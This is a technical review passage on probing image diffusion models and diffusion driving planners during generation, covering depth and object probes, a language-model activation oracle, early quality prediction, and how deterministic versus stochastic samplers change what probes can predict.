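When a researcher probes a model during generation, the picture to label doesn't exist until the last step. To find out whether activations partway through a run predict where the main object will appear, for example, the researcher would:

1. Choose a prompt and a seed, run the sampler to the end and save the activations at every step.
2. Label the finished image, usually with another model.
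3. Repeat this for many prompts and seeds.
4. Train a separate probe for each layer and step to predict the final label from the saved activations.
5. Score the probes on images from new prompts.

All the activations from one generation run share one label, although the early ones come from inputs that are almost pure noise. A probe applied to those early activations is therefore predicting the label of the finished image. It can succeed because the activations already reflect the coming image or because the prompt makes one outcome likely.

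The labelling model introduces its own errors. A depth probe, for example, learns to match that model's depth estimates, including its mistakes. Researchers also tend to discard images that the labelling model can't handle. They can only do this after generation, so the scores apply only to runs that ended in an image the model could label.

The noisy states can also differ from noised photographs at the same noise level, because each step starts from the previous step's output and errors accumulate. Guidance shifts the states further. In the earlier pixel example, guidance with w = 5 changed the predicted noise from −0.9 to −1.3. At t = 500, this raises the clean estimate from 0.26 to 1.63, which is outside the real pixel range of −1 to 1.

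The main studies of generation avoid this mismatch by training and testing their probes on generated states, but none measured how much those states differ from noised photographs.

### Depth and objects in early steps

Chen and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of study in 2023. They generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 15 steps, each from its own prompt and seed. One outside model, TRACER, outlined the most eye-catching object in each image, and another, MiDaS, estimated the relative depth of every pixel. They then removed sexual and violent images, visibly corrupted images (roughly 10%), pictures without depth (such as black-and-white comic art), and images in which TRACER found no object. Of the remaining 617 images, they used 246 for training and 371 for testing.

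The probes were small. In a layer with a 16 × 16 grid and 1,280 channels, the depth probe has 1,280 weights. It applies the same weights at every grid position, which gives a 16 × 16 depth map, and then enlarges the map to 512 × 512 pixels. The object probe works in the same way but has two sets of weights, one for the object and one for the background. Its score is the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap:

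Dice = 2 × (area in both outlines) / (area of one + area of the other)

The score for depth is the root-mean-square error, so lower is better. The denoiser's scores below are for self-attention layers in the second half of the U-Net:

| Activations from | Step | Object (Dice) | Depth (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
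| VAE | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Untrained denoiser, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The denoiser's scores rose steeply over the first five steps and then levelled off. The untrained baseline comes from step 15, but an untrained network would probably do no better at step 5, where its input is noisier. Convolutional layers generally gave weaker results than self-attention layers. They improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 × 8, which let a small filter cover much of the image.

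If these activations encode position, as Loos and Linhardt found in Stable Diffusion 1.5, some of the probe's 0.84 score may come from the typical positions of objects. Retraining the probe with shuffled outlines would show how much, but this control is missing.

The images decoded at these early steps look like noise to a person. In one example, the probe outlined the main object at step 2, when TRACER couldn't find it in the decoded image. In another, the probe recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, while MiDaS failed on the decoded images until step 11.

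### Moving an object by editing activations

Chen and colleagues then tested whether changing these activations would change the picture. For each test image, they made five copies of the object's outline, each shifted by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. They generated the image again from the same prompt and seed, but paused the denoiser at each self-attention layer in the second half of the U-Net during the first five steps. At each pause, they used the probe's gradient to adjust the activation until the probe predicted the shifted outline. The denoiser then continued from the edited activation.

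The object in the new image overlapped the shifted outline with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the null baseline, which measures overlap between the shifted outline and the object in the unedited image. The baseline is this high because a large object still overlaps its old position after the shift. For depth, the researchers shifted the whole depth map and edited all the self-attention layers during the first three steps. The median error was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the unedited images.

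Chen and colleagues also inserted a second object into the depth map of a few scenes. A new object appeared at the matching place in the image, and when they increased its depth, it became blurred or smaller. Editing more than the first few steps had almost no further effect, and edits late in generation couldn't effectively move an object.

This is good evidence that the early activations influence the layout. The null baseline was no edit rather than a random edit of the same size, but a random edit would be unlikely to put the object in the requested place. The experiment doesn't show whether the model normally places objects this way, because optimizing the activations in many layers may produce values that never occur in an ordinary run.

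### Questions in plain language

Each of these probes answers a single question, which the researcher has to choose before training. Yamamoto and colleagues replaced the probe with a language model that researchers can ask any question about the image being generated. Their Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

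At 512 × 512 resolution, one transformer block produces 1,024 image tokens of 1,536 values each. A small convolutional network treats these tokens as a 32 × 32 grid, shrinks the grid to 8 × 8 and converts each position into a vector the same size as Llama's word vectors. The oracle receives these 64 vectors followed by a question, such as "What color is the capital letter A?"

To train it, Yamamoto and colleagues generated images from 500,000 prompts in 28 steps and saved the activations of blocks 8, 14 and 20 at steps 6, 13 and 21, when the latent was still about 91%, 77% and 47% noise. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote about 2.5 million questions with answers. For each image, two questions were about the prompt's content and three were about details the prompt left open. The researchers discarded many questions that GPT-5.6 Luna could answer without seeing the prompt or the image.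 They trained a separate oracle for each of the three steps, and each took about nine days on one GPU.

Each oracle has 197 million trainable parameters, compared with 1,280 for a depth probe, so it may do much of the interpretation itself.

The test used 1,000 new prompts and 6,000 questions. The baselines were the oracle with no activations, the oracle with activations from the wrong image, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a vision-language model that looked at the decoded clean estimate. At step 6, the percentages of correct answers were:

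| Reader | Questions about the prompt | Questions about other details |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, no activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Oracle, shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Vision-language model | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Oracle | 55.3% | 66.6% |

These figures come from a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yamamoto and colleagues used it because the first judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, had written the training answers and might give higher scores to similar wording. The two judges agreed on more than 90% of the oracle's answers, although nobody checked either against human judgments. The oracle also beat all three baselines at steps 13 and 21. Each oracle's accuracy generally fell with distance from the step on which it was trained.

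### Which content becomes readable first

Between steps 6 and 21, the oracle's accuracy on questions about the prompt stayed about the same, while its accuracy on other details tended to rise. The rise was small for the placement and presence of objects, lighting and viewpoint, and larger for textures, exact types of object, clothing, hair and colours. Accuracy on material and colour improved mostly between steps 6 and 13, and accuracy on the number of objects improved mostly between steps 13 and 21.

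This order fits the usual account in which generation proceeds from layout to detail, and it extends Chen and colleagues' findings to many more properties. But some categories are easier to guess than others, because questions about presence typically have a yes-or-no answer, while a question about colour has many possible answers. Changes in accuracy within a category are therefore more informative than differences between categories. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a low score at step 6 could also mean that the information was present but the oracle couldn't extract it. A high score doesn't show that the property is settled either, since the outcome can still change even when forecasts are usually right.

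### Steering and attribution with the oracle

If the oracle relied on accidental patterns in the activations, then changing the diffusion model to suit its answers shouldn't change the images in the intended way. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by adding a LoRA, a small set of trainable weights, to the diffusion model. To make images look like pencil sketches, they trained these weights until the oracle, reading block 20 at step 6, preferred "Pencil" to "Photography" as the medium. For each question, the loss was

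L = log(1 + exp(b − a))

where a and b are the average log-probabilities per token that the oracle gives to the desired and undesired answers. A second term kept its answers to general questions, such as what the main subject was, close to the original ones.

They tried eight attributes, including four artistic styles, golden-hour light and rain, with 32 test prompts each. A stronger edit succeeds more often but changes more of the picture, so they compared methods at equal limits on DreamSim, a measure of how different two images look. At the strictest limit, the oracle's edits succeeded for 41% of images, compared with 17% for Concept Sliders, an existing method based on pairs of text prompts, and 16% for edits trained with the vision-language model. At the loosest limit, Concept Sliders succeeded for 76%, close to the oracle's 81%. Yamamoto and colleagues chose each method's edit strength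 on the same prompts they used for the final scores, so all these figures may be somewhat too high.

They also used the oracle to find parts of the diffusion model that influence an attribute. For pairs of prompts such as "red door" and "blue door", they generated both images from the same seed. They then scored 1,375 components, mainly attention heads and MLPs, by attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching:

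score = (component's output in run A − its output in run B) · g

Here g is the average gradient of the oracle's preference for answer A over answer B with respect to that output. A high score means that swapping the component's output should change the oracle's answer.

To see whether the scores also held for the finished picture, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring components' outputs with those from the other run at all 28 steps. Across five attributes, the image took on the other run's value this often:

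| Components chosen by | 4 swapped | 32 swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Vision-language model | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Oracle | 56.2% | 86.3% |

With 32 components, the oracle succeeded for 87.5% of pairs that differed in artistic style, compared with 12.5% for the vision-language model, but both methods succeeded for 87.5% of pairs that differed in the colour of a door.

Some of the success may come from copying much of the other image. MLPs in the first few blocks, especially block 0, scored highly for every attribute, and replacing their outputs throughout a run copies much more than the door's colour. Yamamoto and colleagues reduced this concern with a further test, in which they trained steering weights on only eight components at a time. Steering succeeded for 34% of images with the top components for the intended attribute, 17% with those for a different attribute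 and 8% with random ones. The top components therefore have a specific but modest connection to the attribute.

### Hidden information or a mismatched baseline

Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the oracle extracts information that the vision-language model can't readily recover from the decoded image. That claim is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the activations contain facts about the final image that the decoded image lacks.

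The noisy latent, the timestep and the prompt together determine the activations, so the activations contain no additional information, but they can make the existing information easier to read. They may also preserve information that is lost in the model's estimate of the clean image. For example, if a door might become either red or blue, the estimate averages the two colours into a purplish blur, while the activations could represent each colour separately.

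The comparison doesn't isolate these effects, because the oracle was trained on millions of questions about these activations, while the vision-language model had no training on blurred clean estimates. On details outside the prompt, the vision-language model scored only 7.6 points higher than the oracle did when given no activations. A fairer baseline would be a vision-language model trained on decoded clean estimates with the same questions. Yamamoto and colleagues didn't test one, so the 23-point gap reflects differences in both inputs and training. The steering and attribution comparisons have the same problem, and in those, gradients also had to pass through the VAE decoder and the vision-language model.

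Chen and colleagues used baselines with similar weaknesses. They decoded the noisy latent rather than the clean estimate, which is much easier to interpret, and gave the result to models designed for ordinary images. Their VAE comparison is better because they trained the probe on the VAE's activations, but the VAE had not learned to handle noisy latents.

Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had the same difficulty predicting how well a finished image would match its prompt. They decoded the clean estimate a fifth of the way through generation and scored it with BLIP-ITM, a model that rates how well an image matches a text. These early scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.52 with BLIP-ITM's scores for the finished images, while a probe trained on activations reached 0.98. Guo and colleagues expected this gap because evaluators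 like BLIP-ITM are trained on finished images. The results show that activations are a convenient source for predicting the final score, but they don't show how well a model trained on the blurred early images could predict it.

### How much a probe reads from the prompt

A probe on a text-to-image model may be reading the prompt rather than the coming image.

*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) directly compared the text encoder, CLIP, with the U-Net. The prompts were 1,000 single nouns, such as "bear", that people had already rated from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, such as whether the thing is dangerous or lightweight. The researchers generated 50 images per noun with DDIM and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from CLIP and from the U-Net's bottleneck and output at each of 50 steps.

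Nearly all the probes did better than chance, including 99.74% of those on the final latent. But the average error was lowest at the last layer of CLIP. It was higher at the bottleneck, where it stayed almost constant from step to step, and higher still at the U-Net's output, where it rose over the early steps and then levelled off. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the model's human-like understanding of objects comes from CLIP, and that the diffusion process acts only as a "visual decoder".

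The labels don't support such a strong conclusion. The rating for "bear" is the same for all 50 bear images, whether the bear is asleep or attacking, so the prompt alone determines it. The denoiser can preserve that information but can't add to it, and each new seed introduces variation that is irrelevant to the rating. Many of the attributes, such as whether people love the object, also aren't visible in an image. The study therefore can't show whether the denoiser represents things that differ between two bear images. Braunstein and colleagues partly recognize this limit and plan to collect ratings of the generated images.

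The study shows that a probe on the denoiser can pass a significance test for hundreds of attributes even when the prompt contains all the information the probe needs. To claim that the probe found information beyond the prompt, a researcher needs labels that the prompt doesn't determine, or at least a baseline that receives only the prompt.

Yamamoto and colleagues used both. A language model given the prompt answered roughly 80% to 90% of questions about the prompt correctly, far better than the oracle did from image activations. The oracle beat that language model at every step on questions about details the prompt left open. It also beat a vision-language model given both the prompt and the decoded image. The oracle's advantage on these details is much better evidence than the CLIP study provides that the image activations contain information specific to one run. The prompt alone is also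 less likely to explain the results of Chen and colleagues' object probe, because a prompt seldom says exactly where the object should go.

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 process text and image tokens together, so probing a different part of the network doesn't separate prompt information from image information. According to Yamamoto and colleagues, Dahary and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the text tokens in such transformers contain substantial information about the final image even in early steps. A probe on text tokens can therefore detect information about the image, just as a probe on image tokens can detect information about the prompt.

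### Predicting quality early

Forecasts could also save computation. People often generate several images from one prompt and keep only the best. If a probe could identify the best run early, the sampler could stop the others.

In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network to predict the finished image's ImageReward from cross-attention maps. ImageReward is a score from a model trained on human preferences. They had noticed that the map for an object was often diffuse when the image model later failed to draw that object. For FLUX, a transformer-based image model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.52 at step 1 of 25, 0.76 at step 5 and 0.79 at step 10. The correlations for SDXL and Qwen-Image were slightly lower but followed the same pattern.

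These correlations are calculated across images from different prompts, and some prompts are harder to draw than others. A probe could score well by detecting a difficult prompt, without using any information about the particular run. The correlation of about 0.5 at step 1, when the latent is nearly pure noise, suggests that this happens, but Cui and colleagues don't report a prompt-only baseline. They also selected test images to cover a wide range of quality, which tends to raise correlations.

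Choosing among seeds for the same prompt is a harder test. When Cui and colleagues used the probe to pick one of ten seeds, average ImageReward rose from 0.71 to 0.82 for SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 for FLUX. The time savings were clearer, since screening ten seeds and finishing only one took 43 seconds instead of 147.

Guo and colleagues report far better results with Probe-Select. They generated 500,000 images per model, with five seeds for each caption, and trained probes on the activations of one layer. After 20% of the generation run, the predicted and actual ImageReward scores had a rank correlation of 0.99 in all four models they tested. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, this correlation rose from 0.29 after 5% of the run to 0.78 after 10% and 0.92 after 15%. For measures other than ImageReward and BLIP-ITM, the correlations at 20% were between 0.64 and 0.86.

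The probe for ImageReward also receives a representation of the prompt. During training, an additional loss pulls the probe's summary of the activations toward this representation, and removing the loss lowered the correlation from 0.99 to 0.66. The prompt evidently matters for the forecast, but measuring how much it predicts by itself would require a probe that receives only the prompt.

Running five seeds for a fifth of the steps and finishing only the best one takes 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.36 of the computation needed to finish all five. Guo and colleagues report that this raised FLUX's average ImageReward from 0.92 to 1.79. But in another experiment with the same model, they report only about 1.36 for the best of 10 seeds and 1.45 for the best of 100. These results are hard to reconcile, because choosing from more seeds should raise the score. Cui and colleagues report a much smaller gain,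 0.04, from ten seeds with the same model and at the same point in the run. It is therefore unclear how well either probe distinguishes between runs of the same prompt.

### Comparing runs within one scene

*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) examined three planners that generate a self-driving car's path by denoising. For each traffic scene, the planner started 16 candidate paths from different noise. The researchers subtracted the scene's average from both the activations and the quality scores before training a linear probe. The probe therefore could not rely on how difficult the scene was, and had to predict which candidates would turn out better than the others.

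For the Alpamayo planner, quality is the average distance in metres from the path that the real driver took, so lower is better. The other two planners receive a score out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. The table shows the average quality of the chosen path when the probe reads activations from the first of 5 to 11 denoiser runs:

| Planner | Random choice | Probe after first run | Best first preview | Best final path |
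|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo, one camera | 3.76 m | 3.09 m | 3.41 m | 1.67 m |
| Alpamayo, four cameras | 1.98 m | 1.72 m | 1.45 m | 0.68 m |
| ReCogDrive-IL | 86.07 | 87.11 | 86.15 | 90.09 |
| HDP | 88.61 | 89.11 | 88.75 | 90.87 |

The probe achieved between a fifth and a third of the improvement possible with a perfect choice. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the quality labels within each scene of Alpamayo's training data, the probe did worse than random choice, so the gain depends on a link between activations and outcomes.

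The "best first preview" column is also relevant to the problem of mismatched baselines. A preview is the planner's clean estimate of the path, and this method selects the candidate whose preview has the best true quality. It uses no learned evaluator, so it avoids the errors one might make on unfamiliar, rough previews. The probe still did better in three of the four cases, so in those cases the activations were a better guide to the final path than the preview's quality was. A model trained on previews might have narrowed the gap.

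The forecasts are far from exact. The probe ranked 64.7% of pairs of Alpamayo paths correctly with one camera and 59.2% with four. For ReCogDrive-IL, it ranked only 48.7% correctly, slightly below chance, even though the chosen paths were better on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a probe can misrank paths of similar quality but still screen out clearly bad ones.

Some of the outcome could be predicted before the denoiser ran. A linear probe on Alpamayo's initial noise did no better than random choice, but an MLP on the same noise reduced the average error to 3.26 m with one camera and to 1.73 m with four, where it almost matched the linear probe on activations. The first run of the denoiser therefore contributes at least partly by making information from the initial noise linearly readable. Zhang and colleagues stress that their probes don't show that a planner estimates the quality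 of its own paths or uses such an estimate.

Waiting until the last denoiser run to choose among candidate paths brought no detectable benefit for Alpamayo and HDP. For ReCogDrive-IL, which normally uses a stochastic sampler, waiting raised the score by another 0.36 points. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the sampler's fresh noise, that benefit fell to 0.06 points, which could not be distinguished from zero. Later noise draws may therefore have affected the outcome in ways that could not be predicted from early activations, but the comparison doesn't prove this because switching samplers also changed the candidate paths.

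## Deterministic and random samplers give a probe different things to predict

The best score a probe can reach from a state partway through generation depends on whether the sampler adds fresh noise afterward. For a dataset of two points, we can calculate the difference exactly.

### Two points and one denoiser

Suppose the data are two equally common one-pixel images, +m and −m. The noisy state is x_t = a x_0 + s e, as before, and the ratio of signal to noise is r = am/s. (This r is different from the r in the sampler formula.) The task is to predict from x_t whether the finished image will be +m or −m.

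An exact stochastic sampler runs the forward process in reverse, so it pairs noisy states with final images exactly as often as noising does. Predicting the outcome is then the same problem as guessing which image someone noised to get x_t. Bayes' rule gives

P(+m given x_t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2amx_t / s²))

This is above one half whenever x_t is positive, so the best prediction is the sign of x_t. If the final image is +m, the state is am + se, and the prediction is correct when e is greater than −r. This has probability Φ(r), the share of a standard bell curve below r. By symmetry, the same holds for −m.

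Under DDIM, the exact denoiser's clean estimate is c_t = m tanh(amx_t / s²), which always has the same sign as x_t. Putting it into the DDIM step gives

x_u = (s_u / s_t) x_t + (a_u − a_t s_u / s_t) c_t

The first coefficient is never negative, and the second is always positive because the ratio a/s rises as the noise falls. So every step preserves the sign, and a positive seed always ends on the positive side. A seed of exactly zero would stay at zero, but the probability of drawing one is zero.

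| r | Best accuracy, stochastic sampler | Best accuracy, deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 2 | 98% | 100% |

The two columns differ only in the sampler. They share the same denoiser and, with small enough steps, the same distribution of states at every noise level. Song and colleagues, who introduced DDIM, explain that training doesn't favour either sampler because the loss depends on how each noisy state relates to the clean image, but not on how the noisy states along a path relate to one another. For a given x_t and t, the activations are identical under both samplers, even though the samplers lead to different outcomes.

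In the earlier example with m = 1, a state of 0.3 at t = 500 had a clean estimate of 0.09, which corresponds to a 54.5% chance of +1. This forecast is accurate for the stochastic sampler. Over many runs from that state, 54.5% would end at +1, and the move to t = 400 alone would change the sign about 40% of the time. Under DDIM, every run from 0.3 ends at +1, even though the clean estimate is still 0.09.

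The same formulas apply to two whole images if m is half the distance between them, and r can then be much larger. For example, if two colour images of 64 × 64 pixels differ by 0.2 in each of their 12,288 values, r is about 3.2 at t = 500 and the best prediction is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 51% for a single value with the same difference. Early predictions can therefore be good under a stochastic sampler too, if the possible outcomes differ in many pixels.

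Lai and colleagues describe a continuous family of samplers, from fully deterministic to stochastic, that all produce the same distributions of states. For a sampler that adds less noise than DDPM, a probe's best score would generally fall between the two columns.

### States that start near the middle

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analyse the same two-point dataset and point out that, by symmetry, the pull on a state is zero at x = 0. Under a stochastic sampler, noise soon moves a state away from this point. A deterministic sampler adds no noise, so a state very close to zero moves away slowly.

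Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, show that sampling can end before such states reach a cluster. They trained a model on 25 separate clusters of points and sampled from it with both methods. DDIM left more samples between clusters than DDPM did, however many steps it took. With nine DDIM steps left, states closer to the midpoint between two clusters than 15% of the gap between them failed to reach either one. With an exact denoiser and very small steps, hardly any seeds would end this way, because both samplers would reproduce the data. Trained models do produce such samples, and a classifier has to assign them a class even though they belong to neither, so the label that DDIM fixes in advance may be close to arbitrary.

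### Why mutual information can't show when meaning appears

*From Seeds to Semantics*, a 2026 study of DDIM by Chen, Wei and colleagues, extends the deterministic half of this argument to any label. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about a label Y is its entropy H(Y), which is 1 bit for a balanced yes-or-no label and about 3.3 bits for ten equally common classes.

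Let F_t be the function that takes a state X_t to the final image under a deterministic sampler, and let C be a classifier that gives each final image one of a finite number of labels. Their Proposition 1 says that at every timestep

I(X_t; Y) = H(Y)

The final image is F_t(X_t), so the label is Y = C(F_t(X_t)). Once X_t is known, Y has only one possible value, so the remaining uncertainty H(Y | X_t) is zero. The mutual information I(X_t; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_t) therefore equals H(Y).

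In the two-point example, the seed and every later DDIM state contain the full 1 bit of information about the outcome, so mutual information stays constant over time. Under the exact stochastic sampler, the state contains about 0.007 bits at r = 0.1, 0.49 bits at r = 1 and 0.91 bits at r = 2. Mutual information can therefore show how the outcome emerges under a stochastic sampler, but not under a deterministic one.

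In a text-to-image model, the proposition holds only if the prompt and the guidance stay fixed or count as part of the input, because F_t also depends on them. It also applies to the whole state rather than to a single layer. A layer can discard information, as the bottleneck in Kang and colleagues' network did, so its activations may contain less than H(Y), and the amount may change during generation.

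The same problem had already come up in ordinary networks. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) considered BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a fixed set of activations. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues therefore see no difference, in terms of information, between a probe that finds grammar in the activations and one that learns the task itself, and they reject Hewitt and Liang's distinction between the two. They also conclude that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

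With a deterministic sampler, as with BERT or an image classifier, the input determines the answer, and all that can change is how easily a probe can read it. Under a stochastic sampler, part of the answer depends on noise the sampler hasn't drawn yet, so no probe can predict that part.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition of the kind that Pimentel and colleagues asked for. They first choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f assigns a probability to every possible label, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one:

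H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f(Y given X) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty without access to X. For a balanced yes-or-no label, it is 1 bit. If the best linear probe always assigns 80% probability to the correct answer, its penalty is 0.32 bits, and the usable information is 0.68 bits. The family must include predictors that ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

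Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. An eavesdropper with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so it contains as much information as the plain text. But a reader who can't break the code gets almost no usable information from it until someone decrypts it. So computation can create usable information, even though it can never increase mutual information.

The seed of a DDIM run determines the final image, so a predictor that could run the denoising steps would get every label right, but a linear probe on the same seed might do no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues saw a mild version of this in the Alpamayo driving planner, where the initial noise helped an MLP, but not a linear probe, to choose a path. If a probe's accuracy rises over a deterministic run, it is because the denoiser has done more of the computation and left less for the probe.

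The apparent starting point also depends on what the researcher measures. In *Early Semantic Commitment in Diffusion Sampling*, Reichherzer ran DDIM from pairs of nearby seeds and compared pairs whose final images had the same meaning with pairs whose final images did not. Although the outcome was fully determined throughout (Proposition 1), the two groups first differed in the denoiser's clean estimates when a² was about 0.00017, and in the noisy states only when a² was about 0.01, roughly 60 times higher. A probe that had to judge individual pairs became useful only after the first difference appeared in the clean estimates.

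### What probes can read from DDIM states

*From Seeds to Semantics* measured usable information along DDIM runs, but it reports accuracy and a normalized form of mutual information instead of Xu and colleagues' I_V. Chen, Wei and colleagues used models of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and faces (CelebA). They generated 500,000 images in 100 DDIM steps for each of the first three datasets, which have ten classes each. For CelebA, they generated 170,000 faces and studied seven attributes, such as smiling or black hair.

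A classifier labelled each final image, and the researchers trained probes to predict that label from the seed or a later state. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA they stored 21 states per run, while for the other two datasets they used only the seed and the final image. Each probe had the same architecture as the classifier that supplied its labels, but different weights.

These probes are fairly large image networks (ResNet-18 for photographs and faces) that receive only the noisy pixels, not the denoiser's activations. The study therefore measures how the sampler arranges outcomes among noisy states, but not what any layer of the denoiser represents. To measure what the denoiser adds, a researcher could train the same kind of probe on its activations at the same step and compare the scores.

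*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Consistency in Diffusion Models* (2023) found that different diffusion models produce very similar images from the same seed when the sampler is deterministic. A probe that predicts labels from seeds may therefore reveal more about the data and the sampling rule than about the particular network.

### The matched-noise baseline

To isolate the effect of the sampler, Chen, Wei and colleagues compared each stored DDIM state with a noised copy of the same final image. They made the copy by adding new forward noise to the finished face until it reached the state's noise level, then had the same kind of probe predict the same label from it. The copy has the same outcome as the state, but its noise is unrelated to the seed that produced the image.

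This baseline also approximates what a probe could read under a stochastic sampler. As in the two-point example, an exact stochastic process produces the same pairs of noisy state and final image as noising does. Any advantage for DDIM states therefore comes from how the deterministic sampler links states to final images.

At the highest noise level, probes on DDIM seeds predicted "Smiling" with 60.87% accuracy, compared with 50.37% for probes on the noised copies (chance is 50%). The test set had 1,000 images, so the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, and the gap is too large to be sampling error. For "Male", probes on the seeds reached 58.93%, while probes on two separate sets of noised copies reached 51.07% and 51.57%. The noised copies caught up as the face became visible. Averaged over the 20 noisy positions, the seeds' advantage for "Male" was only about 3 points, and each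 set of noised copies did as well or better at a few positions.

The probe's 60.87% accuracy on the seed also illustrates the difference between information and usable information. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, and by Proposition 1 the seed contains all of that information, but the probe's answers captured about 3.6% of it.

### Some seeds are easier to read than others

Chen, Wei and colleagues next divided the runs by how confident the labelling classifier was about the final image. They made ten groups for each class-label dataset and five for each face attribute, then trained and tested separate probes on each group:

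| Group | Chance | Seed | Halfway through | Final image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most confident | 10% | 47.0% | 56.9% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, least confident | 10% | 18.1% | 21.8% | 41.4% |
| CelebA, most confident | 50% | 74.3–89.2% | 89.9–97.0% | 99.4–99.9% |
| CelebA, least confident | 50% | 48.9–52.2% | 51.0–56.9% | 61.3–86.4% |

The CelebA figures are ranges over the seven attributes. Several overlap heavily, so they aren't seven independent tests. For example, the labels for lipstick and heavy makeup agreed on 94% of faces.

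Part of the gap in CIFAR-10 comes from unreliable labels. In the least confident group, even a probe on the finished image matched the label only 41.4% of the time, so a probe on the seed had little chance of doing well. The gap is smaller, but still present, when the seed probes' scores are measured as a share of the distance from chance to the final-image score. By that measure, they reached 42% in the most confident group and 26% in the least confident one.

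Unreliable labels can't explain the MNIST results. In the ninth group, which is the second least confident, a probe on the finished digit matched the label 99.94% of the time. A probe on the seed matched it only 48.24% of the time, compared with 84.19% in the most confident group. The seed probe probably does worse on less confident images because they come from seeds near a boundary between two outcomes, where a probe that misplaces the boundary slightly will get many labels wrong. Work by Ashiq and colleagues makes this plausible, but *From Seeds to Semantics* doesn't measure how far seeds are from such boundaries. The split also can't identify readable seeds in advance, because the confidence score requires the finished image.

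### Two controls

In the first control, Chen, Wei and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels among runs in the same confidence group and retrained the probes. The probes memorized many of the shuffled labels, averaging 76% training accuracy, but scored 10.03% on new runs, where chance is 10%. Memorizing arbitrary labels therefore doesn't explain the original scores on new runs. The control can't rule out a leak between training and test data, because the researchers shuffled the labels of the two sets separately, and a run that appeared in both would have had unrelated labels. Like other controls that shuffle labels one by one, it is also a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's control task.

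The second control replaced DDIM with DDPM but kept the same MNIST seeds and denoiser. The researchers labelled the new images, sorted them by confidence again and trained new probes on the seeds. Accuracy was between 9.78% and 10.18% for every combination of training and test group, whereas with DDIM it had been between 29.21% and 84.19% when probes were tested on the group they were trained on.

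The result confirms that how well the seed predicts the outcome depends on the sampler. This is also expected from the theory, because at this noise level a is about 0.007 and r is tiny unless the images are far apart. The control covers only seeds, on one simple dataset, and doesn't show how quickly the outcome becomes readable in later states under DDPM.

### Do the scores describe the run or the probe?

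These figures may reflect the probe and the labelling classifier as much as the diffusion process. A different probe might extract more information from the seed, and a different classifier would assign different labels. Chen, Wei and colleagues accept this and define accessibility relative to a stated property, labelling classifier and type of probe.

That reply is sound for comparisons where only the sampler changes. DDIM seeds and noised copies had the same labels and type of probe, so neither the labels nor the type of probe can easily explain the 10-point gap for "Smiling". The reply doesn't support claims about how much of the outcome is readable in absolute terms, or about when a property first becomes readable.

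In the study, linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear method that the researchers used to visualize MNIST seeds, classified the seeds more accurately than the larger convolutional probe did. It classified 91.91% of the most confident group correctly, compared with 84.19% for the probe, and 77.40% of the fifth group, compared with 62.88%. The procedures differed, so the exact gaps may not mean much, but a researcher who relied on the convolutional probe's score alone would have underestimated how accessible the digit was.

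The second concerns the order in which face attributes became readable. In the most confident group, black hair reached 90% accuracy 10% of the way through generation, smiling at 40% and a slightly open mouth at 55%. In the fourth of the five groups, black hair never reached 90% accuracy, and lipstick and "Male" were the first to do so, 75% of the way through. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that their data don't support a general order from coarse to fine. The order that Yamamoto and colleagues found with their oracle may likewise depend on the questions and images they used.

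### What a study has to report about its sampler

Suppose a probe predicts the final sign in the two-point example with 84% accuracy at r = 1. No probe could do better if the sampler is stochastic, but if it is deterministic, the probe gets 16% of cases wrong even though the state determines every answer. Readers therefore can't interpret the score without knowing how much fresh noise the sampler adds. They also need to know the number of steps, the guidance strength and any prompt, because these help determine which image a state leads to.

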